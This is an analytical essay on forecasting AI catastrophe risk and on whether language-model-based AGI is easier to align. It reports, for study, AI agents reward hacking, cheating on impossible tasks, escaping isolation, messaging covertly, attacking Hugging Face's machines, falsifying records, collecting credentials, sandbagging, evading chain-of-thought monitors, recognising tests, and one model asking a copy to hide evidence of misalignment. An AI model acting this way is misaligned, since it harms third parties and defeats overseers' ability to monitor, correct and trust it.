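But the search for better methods also takes compute. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to media reports that Epoch AI summarises. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports, from a review of past advances, that developers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important ones. Gains from better data might not face this limit, since capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI's essay on software progress concludes that AI would speed up the search but that an extreme acceleration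 is unlikely, with about a 15% chance that efficiency could improve 100,000-fold in a year.

### Compute spent when the model runs

A developer can also improve a model's performance by spending more compute each time someone uses it. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, do this by writing out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that increasing run-time compute tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing compute in pre-training, the first stage of training, by a factor of 3 to 10. The gains often level off after run-time compute has grown a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold.

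In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure separately how much reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had improved the models. On a set of hard mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 percentage points when the length of reasoning stayed the same. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain, but users pay for that extra reasoning each time they use it. On two other tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

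Some surprises would be less alarming if the gains came from using more compute to run each copy of a model. If each copy needs 100 times as much compute, a company can run only 1% as many on launch day. The first human-level AI might cost more than a human worker, which would give researchers time to study it and policymakers time to react before it spread through the economy. Thieves would gain less from stealing a model they could not afford to run widely. But a person who needs only a few answers, perhaps about a biological weapon, could still pay for a lot of reasoning on each one.

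Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that longer tasks cost more for people as well as for AI, so the relevant figure is AI's cost as a share of the human cost. Suppose last year's model did a one-hour job for $5 that a person would do for $100, and this year's model does a four-hour job for $20 that a person would do for $400. The cost per job has quadrupled but is still 5% of the human price, so the improvement did not come from run-time spending in Ord's sense. Redwood Research concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable spending.

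Prices support part of each view. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the tests stayed the same or rose because developers moved to larger models and longer reasoning. On some tests, a significant part of the apparent progress came from using more expensive models. So a capability may be expensive when it first appears, but it soon becomes cheap.

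The usual efficiency estimates count only training compute, so they attribute gains from longer reasoning to better methods. Ord also argues that more reliance on run-time compute will weaken training-compute thresholds. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* replies that these gains diminish and then stop, so a small model can't match a much larger one just by thinking longer, and the thresholds keep some of their value. A surprise that comes mostly from run-time spending should change a risk estimate less than an equally large surprise from better methods, because the gains may soon level off and the model will take longer to spread.

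### Two surprises of the same size

Suppose a forecaster expects training compute and efficiency each to grow fivefold this year, so that effective compute grows 25-fold. Instead it grows 75-fold, either because training compute grows 15-fold or because efficiency does. Using the average k above, the best model is about four months ahead of the forecast in both cases.

The table shows how the forecaster's probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity this century might change. All the figures are invented, and the forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive by 2100.

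| | Before the news | Surprise from compute | Surprise from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives before 2035 | 40% | 42% | 46% |
| Risk if AGI arrives before 2035 | 20% | 22% | 22% |
| Risk if AGI arrives later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Added risk from misuse of weaker AI | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| **Total risk** | **16%** | **17%** | **18.5%** |

Faster-than-expected progress raises the chance of an early AGI less when it comes from computing power than when it comes from algorithms, because developers have used up some of the spending they could have done later. Algorithmic gains are better evidence that fast progress will continue. They also increase the risk of misuse by making it cheaper to match old models. If that cost falls 15-fold a year instead of fivefold, a thousandfold drop takes 2.6 years instead of 4.3.

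The risk from an early AGI rises to 22% in both cases, but for different reasons. After the algorithmic surprise, more developers are close to AGI and regulators know less about what those developers are doing. After the compute surprise, takeoff may be faster, because developers have more chips to run AI researchers on, and more software improvements remain for those researchers to find.

A forecaster who worries mainly about a sudden takeoff could reasonably consider the compute surprise worse than the algorithmic one. It would be worse if it raised the risk from an early AGI above about 25.5%, instead of to 22%. Someone who worries more about weapons spreading to many people would consider the algorithmic surprise worse by a wider margin.

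Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 is closer to the algorithmic case, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic has kept most of the details secret, so other developers will probably take longer to benefit than assumed in the table's misuse figure.

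## Would AI built on language models be easier to align?

Nearly all the AI progress that has surprised forecasters in recent years has come from large language models. Each surprise makes it more likely that the first AGI will arrive early and that it will be a language model or a system built around one. Early arrival raises the risk of catastrophe, but if language models are easier to align than the alternatives, building AGI from them lowers it, so the total risk could rise or fall.

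### A weighted average over paradigms

The risk once AGI arrives is an average of the risks under each paradigm, weighted by the chance that the paradigm gets there first:

P(catastrophe, given AGI) = sum over all paradigms of P(the paradigm reaches AGI first) × P(catastrophe, given that it does)

Suppose a forecaster gives language models a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. They put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if that happens and 30% if another paradigm gets there first, so the total risk is 20%. Language models then improve much faster than expected, which the forecaster thinks is four times as likely if language models will reach AGI first as if they won't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that language models get there first rises to 80%, and the total risk falls to 14%.

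The same news also means there is less time to prepare. If the forecaster raises both conditional risks by a quarter for that reason, the total is 17.5%, still lower than before the news. The forecaster would have to raise both by about 43% to return to the original total.

For a forecaster who already gave language models a 90% chance, the same evidence raises that chance to only about 97% and lowers their total risk estimate from 12% to 10.5%, so a 14% rise in the conditional risks would cancel the benefit. Someone who thinks language models are the more dangerous kind, with the 10% and 30% swapped, should raise that estimate from 20% to 26%.

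### Agents trained on games

Jan Leike, who co-led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in December 2022 that he thought the AI paradigm had changed in a way that favored alignment. A few years earlier, he wrote in the post, which is quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, the likely path to AGI had seemed to be training agents from scratch, by reinforcement learning, in a wide range of games. Such agents would pursue simple goals, such as surviving or winning, and would know little about human values. Their developers would have had to construct an objective that captured those values.

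DeepMind (2021) trained agents of roughly this kind. They started with no knowledge and trained on tasks that a program generated in response to their behaviour, and each generation learned partly from the one before. *How DeepMind's generally capable agents were trained*, a forum discussion of the work, includes a prediction that such agents would be very hard to align, because people would have to express human values in the very limited language used to give the agents their goals.

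A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it absorbs a great deal about what people want and object to before it can do anything dangerous. *Alignment is proven tractable* argues that much of the older thinking about AI risk assumed that nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that people have not revised their arguments since language models made this partly possible.

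There was early evidence that this knowledge grows with scale and is easy to use. *A General Language Assistant* (2021) tested how far a written prompt alone could steer a model towards helpful and honest answers. The benefit on tests related to alignment grew with model size, and the prompt barely reduced the ability of large models. A forum post, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, presented the result as evidence that stronger AIs have better internal models of human values, and that a little training can connect those internal models to behaviour.

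But a model can know what people want without doing it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that making a language model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent, so they trained theirs further on people's judgements. A commenter on Leike's post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, who agreed with his contrast, asked how anyone could tell which values the training text had failed to teach and whether the later training had filled the gaps.

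Language models also have the advantage that their basic training gives them no obvious drive of their own. Each correction concerns only the next fragment of text, so the model gets no reward for steering later events, whereas an agent in a game is rewarded for early moves that help it much later. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) argues that text prediction therefore seems resistant to forming inner goals. It gives ordinary research a good chance of solving alignment for such systems within ten years.

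### Goals and plans in plain words

The remaining two features are goals that people can state in words and reasoning that people can read. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) base their argument on these features in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs, observations and plans in text files. In one experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents. One agent began the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it winning over its neighbours, and anyone could read its reasons in the files.

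Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design removes or shrinks three familiar problems. The first is reward misspecification, in which the reward measures something slightly different from what the designer wants. Researchers who wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets kept circling the same ones and never finished the race. A language agent doesn't need a reward like these. Its user writes "put the red bricks on the blue ones", and the model interprets this as a request to stack the bricks, not to flip one over.

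The second problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but isn't the one its designers intended. Agents that learned to open chests in a world with few keys kept collecting keys when there were far more keys than chests. Others learned to seek a yellow diagonal line, and when later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they tended to go for the gem. Their training hadn't separated colour from shape, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which one the designers meant. People can tell a language agent which one matters.

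The third problem is that people can't see why a neural network acts as it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model inside the agent is hard to interpret. But they point out that human neurons are too, and that we still understand each other through stated beliefs and aims.

### From 10% to 0.05%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify the argument, starting from four premises in Carlsmith's 2021 report. The probability of each premise is conditional on AGI existing and the earlier premises being true.

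| Premise | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some misaligned systems meet situations in which they seek power and do great damage | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
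| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Product** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

The starting figure is a little higher than the 8% that follows from Carlsmith's overall estimate, because it leaves out his 80% probability that people will have strong incentives to build such systems.

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the first and third premises. In the large version, the probability of each falls tenfold while that of the second only halves, which together cuts the risk 200-fold. If the second premise stayed at 0.65, the risk would still fall to 0.1%, but if either the first or the third stayed at 0.4, it would fall only to 0.5%. The modest version halves the probabilities of the first and third premises and cuts the risk about fivefold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the effect as roughly tenfold, which lies between their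 two calculations.

They lower the probability of the first premise because developers can state a goal in words and add constraints such as "do not harm humans". They lower the second by less, arguing that even an imperfect language agent would seek power in fewer situations. They lower the third because people, or weaker AI systems working automatically, can read an agent's plans and shut it down if it is plotting something. Language agents do not change the probability of the fourth.

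The figures also depend on how likely developers are to use language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect them to, since language agents can plan, are easy to instruct and are easier to understand, which customers and governments like. But the 0.05% estimate requires near certainty about this. A 10% chance that AGI comes from another paradigm with Carlsmith's original risk would alone contribute 1 percentage point, 20 times the whole estimate. The modest estimate of 1.9% is about what one would get if language agents carried no risk and another paradigm, with Carlsmith's original risk, had a 19% chance of reaching AGI first.

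The same arithmetic applies to the chance that the argument is mistaken. The two big cuts both assume that the words in the files are a reliable guide to what the agent will do. If they aren't, both cuts fail, so multiplying them as if they were independent safeguards is misleading. A forecaster who accepts the large cuts but thinks the words have a 20% chance of being a poor guide should put the risk at about 2%. The objections below are mostly reasons to think the chance of the words being a poor guide is substantial.

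### A model with aims of its own

Suppose the language model inside the agent, some future GPT-10, has developed goals of its own. Someone asks the agent to organise a Valentine's Day party, and the model writes a plan that does so but also secretly serves those goals.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise this case and think it is less worrying than it sounds. In their design, the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to slant them. It also can't learn while the agent runs, so it would have to write any long-term plot in the text files, where people could see it. If doubts remain, the agent could be set to act only when, say, ten copies of the model all recommend the same plan, or an older and less capable model could check each plan for danger.

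This reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because developers now train language models specifically to act as agents, so a model almost certainly recognises the role. Ten copies of one model would also share any hidden aim and might well agree on the same bad plan. Using an older model as the checker is a better safeguard, but it works only while that model can understand the newer one's plans.

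The training has changed too. In *Foom & Doom 2*, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why today's models mostly behave well and why he expects this to wear off. He thinks a language model's abilities come overwhelmingly from imitation, since it writes a sentence because a person would have written it in similar circumstances. People who write kindly are seldom pretending as part of a ruthless scheme, so a model that imitates them is seldom pretending either.

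Training on people's approval then removes the rude and incoherent behaviour, but it rewards sincere niceness and a convincing pretence of it equally, so the ratio between the two stays the same. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a test. This rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects it to favour false niceness. With invented numbers, imitation training might leave a model with 45 parts sincere niceness, 5 parts false niceness and 50 parts nonsense. Training on approval would turn this into 90 parts sincere and 10 parts false, and heavy training on success might turn that into 70 and 30.

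Byrnes does not think today's models are secretly scheming, and he calls his picture oversimplified. He also says developers can surely reduce the damage, for instance by fixing tasks that a model can pass by cheating. But his point still bears directly on Carlsmith's first premise. A coding model that earns reward when its program passes a test can learn to replace the test with one that always passes. This is the same failure as the boat that went in circles, and it can happen even when the user states the goal in plain English, because a reward formula has already shaped the model's habits in training.

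### Stated reasons and real ones

Language models sometimes give reasons for their answers that are not the real ones. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints toward wrong answers to the questions, and the models often produced a chain of thought that argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. If an agent did the same, its written plans could look harmless while something else determined its actions.

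Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried to reproduce it. The first reply is weaker, because an agent that reads emails and web pages will often encounter biased text, some of it written to mislead it. Experiments are needed to tell whether later models report their reasons faithfully, since one model's success on one type of hint is weak evidence.

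A commenter on their essay took the worry further, pointing out that people plan using beliefs and desires stored in the brain, most of which they could never write down. If a language agent can use only what is in its files, it may plan worse than a person, and developers will be tempted to let the network do more of the work internally. If it already uses more than what is in its files, the files are an incomplete record. Keeping an agent's reasoning readable may therefore make it less capable, and the loss could grow as tasks become harder.

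People must also be able to follow what they read. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike describes current alignment work as on "easy mode" because researchers still understand the models' outputs. He is more optimistic than ever, but says many current methods would not work the same way once models do things people can't follow.

### Opaque networks

All deep networks are hard to inspect. A single artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars, because the network can save space by storing two ideas together if they rarely appear together. Training a network to predict text limits what it writes but doesn't determine how it makes its predictions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's comparison with human neurons is only partly reassuring, because people can guess at one another's motives through a shared biology that a language model lacks.

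How much the opacity of language models should change a forecaster's estimate depends on the alternative. Agents trained from scratch on games are also deep networks, and they don't explain themselves in words, so opacity is no reason to prefer them. Opacity would count against language models if the alternative were a program that people could read line by line, but few people expect that sort of AI to reach AGI first. Opacity should therefore raise the risk under nearly every paradigm and affect the comparison between paradigms much less.

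One commenter on *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* distinguished checking what an AI does from checking why it does it. Checking what it does is usually easier than doing the work oneself, which is a large part of Leike's case for optimism. But an AI with bad motives will choose the outputs most likely to get past the checker, which makes even this kind of checking hard and good behaviour weaker evidence of alignment.

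### Those who doubt that language models lead to AGI

Some prominent researchers think AGI will require a different paradigm from language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but won't be a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls language models a dead end because they can't keep learning from experience while they work, according to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*.

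If these sceptics are right, fast progress in language models is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive or how easy it will be to align. They consider the progress about equally likely whether or not language models lead to AGI, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and neither the weights nor the total risk should change. A less certain sceptic should update a little. Suppose they give language models a 10% chance of reaching AGI first and think the progress is twice as likely in that case. That 10% then rises to 18%. Using the earlier conditional risks of 10% if language models get there first and 30% if they don't, the total risk falls from 28% to 26.4%.

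Progress in language models can still matter indirectly, even if they don't lead to AGI. According to a reader's summary in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky doubts that current methods will scale to AGI, but allows that the money flooding into the field might lead to a method that does. The chips bought for language models would also be available for whatever replaced them. So someone who considers language models a dead end could reasonably become slightly more worried by their success.

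Scepticism does not imply a long wait, either. Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Language models of the present type are about nine years old, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance, and a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning itself, the median wait is 16 years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within five.

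One objection is that if a much more powerful paradigm existed, somebody would have found it already. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go unnoticed for years, but gives examples that did, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat that players took up in 2025. These examples show that it can happen, but luggage did not have thousands of well-paid researchers working on it, as AI does.

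### Byrnes on the paradigm after this one

In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer, surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become while still behaving in a friendly way, asks Byrnes how this should change his P(doom). Byrnes's P(doom) is high, and good behaviour by language models does little to lower it because he expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI.

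Byrnes calls it brain-like AGI, meaning AI that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. It would learn continually from reward and make plans with its own model of the world. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says its safety problems would be more like those of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself, than those of a language model. So he expects more capable versions of the agents that Leike was glad to leave behind.

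Brain-like AGI might understand people very well without sharing their values. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man stand in a queue and then get ice cream. The observer learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but wants to join it only if they already like ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An AI without such drives would learn facts from watching people but acquire none of their values, much as a hunter can understand an animal's mind without wishing it well. Knowledge of human values, the first advantage of language models, would then only help the AI pursue the goals it already had.

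Its desires would come from a reward function that programmers write in code, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows what code would stop such a system from trying to kill everyone. The table shows how the four features might change from one kind of system to the next. Its middle column also reflects Leike's warning about outputs that people can't follow.

| Feature | Language agents of 2023 | Language models with heavy reinforcement learning | Brain-like AGI |
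|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | Learned from text, which also shapes behaviour | Learned from text, but reward shapes more of the behaviour | Learned as facts, with no pull on behaviour |
| Goals | Stated in words | Stated in words, on top of habits formed by reward | Formed by a reward function in code |
| Reasoning | Plans in text files | Written out, for as long as people can follow it | Need not be in words |
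| Drive of its own | None obvious | Possibly some, from rewards for success | Built in from the start |

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He thinks programmers will be able to choose an AI's innate drives, and that human compassion may come from the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code in the brain. He is trying to work out what that code is.

Byrnes doubts the argument that safe language models could do this work because they will be very capable by the time the next paradigm arrives. He thinks they are trustworthy enough but not competent enough to make a large difference, and he expects them to help a human discover the next paradigm rather than discover it themselves. He also points out that almost none of the capable people who could be working on the safety of reward-trained agents today are doing so. He roughly guesses that a thousand times more money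 and effort goes into making such agents powerful than into making them safe, and he sees no reason why that would change if AI did the research.

He doesn't think a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one either, if both keep learning. If the stronger AI has spent six months building up a company, the supervisor can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision depends on everything the stronger AI learned in those months. The supervisor would have to learn the same things, and its own aims might change in the process.

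Leike proposes an easier target in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers need only build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that model can then work on aligning harder systems. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field. This addresses the point about competence better than the point about effort. A language model that could help invent a new paradigm could probably also help design the reward function for it, but only if the company running the model asked for that. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments also needed a test to score each attempt, and nobody has such a test for a system that doesn't exist yet.

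If Byrnes is right about the order of events, the weighted average needs a second stage, because the paradigm that reaches AGI first may not be the one that causes the catastrophe. Suppose AGI built on language models carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that, if the world avoids that catastrophe, there is a 60% chance that a reward-trained successor replaces them before anyone knows how to align it, and that such a successor carries a 40% risk. The total risk is 5% plus 0.95 × 0.6 × 40%, or about 28%. If language models had time to do enough alignment research to reduce the 60% to 20%, the total would be about 13%. Faster progress in language models could lower the 60% by providing better AI researchers sooner, or raise it by bringing the successor closer.

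## Does the evidence show that language models are easy to align?

The argument that language models lower the risk depends on four features of the models: they know human values, their goals are stated in words, their reasoning is readable, and they have no obvious drives of their own. When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made this argument in 2023, they could examine only fairly simple agents. Developers have since trained language models much more heavily to succeed at long tasks, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is stronger for some of these features than for others.

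### Goals stated in words

Today's models usually do what people tell them, and clear instructions make a large difference. In one experiment, a language model acted as a stock trader under pressure from its managers, one of whom passed on news of a merger that was not yet public. The model traded on the tip, which is illegal. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when standing instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. *Alignment will happen by default*, a forum essay from late 2025, argues that the model was doing what its managers seemed to want and stopped once they made their wishes plain.

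Newer models also seem to behave better than older ones in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks.

Instructions are less reliable when a task is impossible. A commenter on the forum essay cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible tasks. It did so despite clear instructions to say if a task was infeasible and not to write code that merely fitted the tests.

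This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In June, METR (2026) found so much reward hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's ability with any confidence. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

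| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

At the recent pace of one doubling every three and a half months, the longest estimate is about 16 months of progress ahead of the shortest. Reward hacking therefore makes it harder to tell how surprising a new model is, as well as how safe it is. METR considered none of the three estimates robust and used other test scores to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

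Developers can make models cheat much less often. The security company Gray Swan tested leading models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions.

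All of these systems are language models, so that alone cannot explain why some cheat about 80 times as often as others. How each company trains its models probably explains much of the difference. A forecaster who thinks language models are easy to align should also consider which company is likely to build AGI first and how much effort it will put into alignment.

### The Hugging Face incident

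The most serious known failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spend six days on its premises investigating agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way around their isolation and began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than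 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly found a general method of producing right answers without solving the tasks. Their reasoning shows they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained each answer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how they had obtained their answers.

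Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." After it paused, another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly took part. The models had learned enough about human values to recognise the problem, but that knowledge did not control what they did.

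OpenAI identifies four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents stopped working on their own task and instead collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Writers on AI risk have long predicted that capable systems would gather resources, since resources help with almost any goal. This behaviour is evidence against the idea that language models have no drive that could lead to power-seeking.

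The incident was not an attempt to take over, though. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They falsified parts of their own records in more than 7% of the transcripts, but these were small tests that a reader could easily notice, and were meant to fool the scorer.

OpenAI also found that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. A separate AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are good evidence about the products people use, but less reassuring about research, where companies run their most capable models before they have finished aligning them. One agent was enough to set up the message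 board, and a hundredfold cut would still have left about a dozen of the 1,200 agents misbehaving.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research phase, so it relies heavily on isolating its models. There have also been other failures besides the one in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Cases* describes other cases, including some in which a model invented data or uploaded files without the user's consent.

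### How bad habits spread from training

OpenAI traced part of the July behaviour to rewards the models had received in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found in its training records that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Byrnes expected heavy reinforcement learning to have this effect.

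Some of the models' habits went well beyond what OpenAI meant to teach. OpenAI trains models that share a task to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this training led agents without the tool to improvise their own channels, even when they were working on unrelated tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during training, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

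Anthropic found a more worrying kind of spread in late 2025, when reward hacking in its experiments led to sabotage and deceit, as Bordoloi (2025) reports in *The Cheating Machine*. According to the forum essay, Anthropic partly remedied this by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, which reduced other kinds of misalignment. The essay infers that a model usually connects cheating with being bad, and that the permission breaks the connection.

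If that explanation is right, a model that has learned people's ideas of good and bad character from text may generalise from a few good actions to many others, which makes it easier to align. But it may also generalise from a few rewarded misdeeds to wider misconduct, so developers have to find and fix even small faults in their training tasks. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

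### Reasoning that people can read

The investigators could explain the July attack largely because the agents had written down what they were doing and why. OpenAI found them highly explicit about trying to deceive the scorer. But readable reasoning is useful only if somebody reads it in time and understands it. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise its significance.

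Monitoring also depends on models having little control over what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this poor control as reassuring for safety. Six months later, a measure of this control had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, comparing reasoning of the same length, according to Forkast. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that saw only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases it should have caught, down from nearly 100%.

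When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When told to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because monitoring currently has no good substitute (The Stack quotes his post).

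The finding also makes the good result from the 54,000 coding tasks harder to interpret. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on Astra's reasoning, some of the fall in flags may have happened because that reasoning revealed less. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because OpenAI's other tests found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope.

Part of the problem is a new design in which some of a model's reasoning never appears in words. An ordinary language model passes each piece of text through its layers once, and a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back. In a looped model, a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. Astra uses this method to a limited extent, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). Looped models can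 match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives every developer a reason to copy the method. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to design. His team's later work supports this. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examined two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that predict text better were better at solving problems without written reasoning, as were models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve a model's control over its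 written reasoning. The team concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

These changes also make models more capable, so some AI progress reduces the advantage language models get from readable reasoning. A forecaster who assumes faster progress therefore can't treat that advantage as fixed.

Researchers may be able to replace some of what they lose by looking inside the network. The forum essay cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who built a simple detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying. They then trained the model to avoid setting it off. Lies fell from 25% to 5% of cases, and the detector kept working. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested one kind of lie in one setting, and a much more capable model might learn to avoid the detector without becoming honest.

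### Models that recognise a test

Most evidence of good behaviour comes from tests, so that evidence is weaker if models act differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi points out that the earlier model already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. He expects later versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

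METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating fairly reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch this, it could probably catch worse faults, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. It saw some grounds for this concern in Sol, which reasoned about the test environment and, in incidents that OpenAI reported, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

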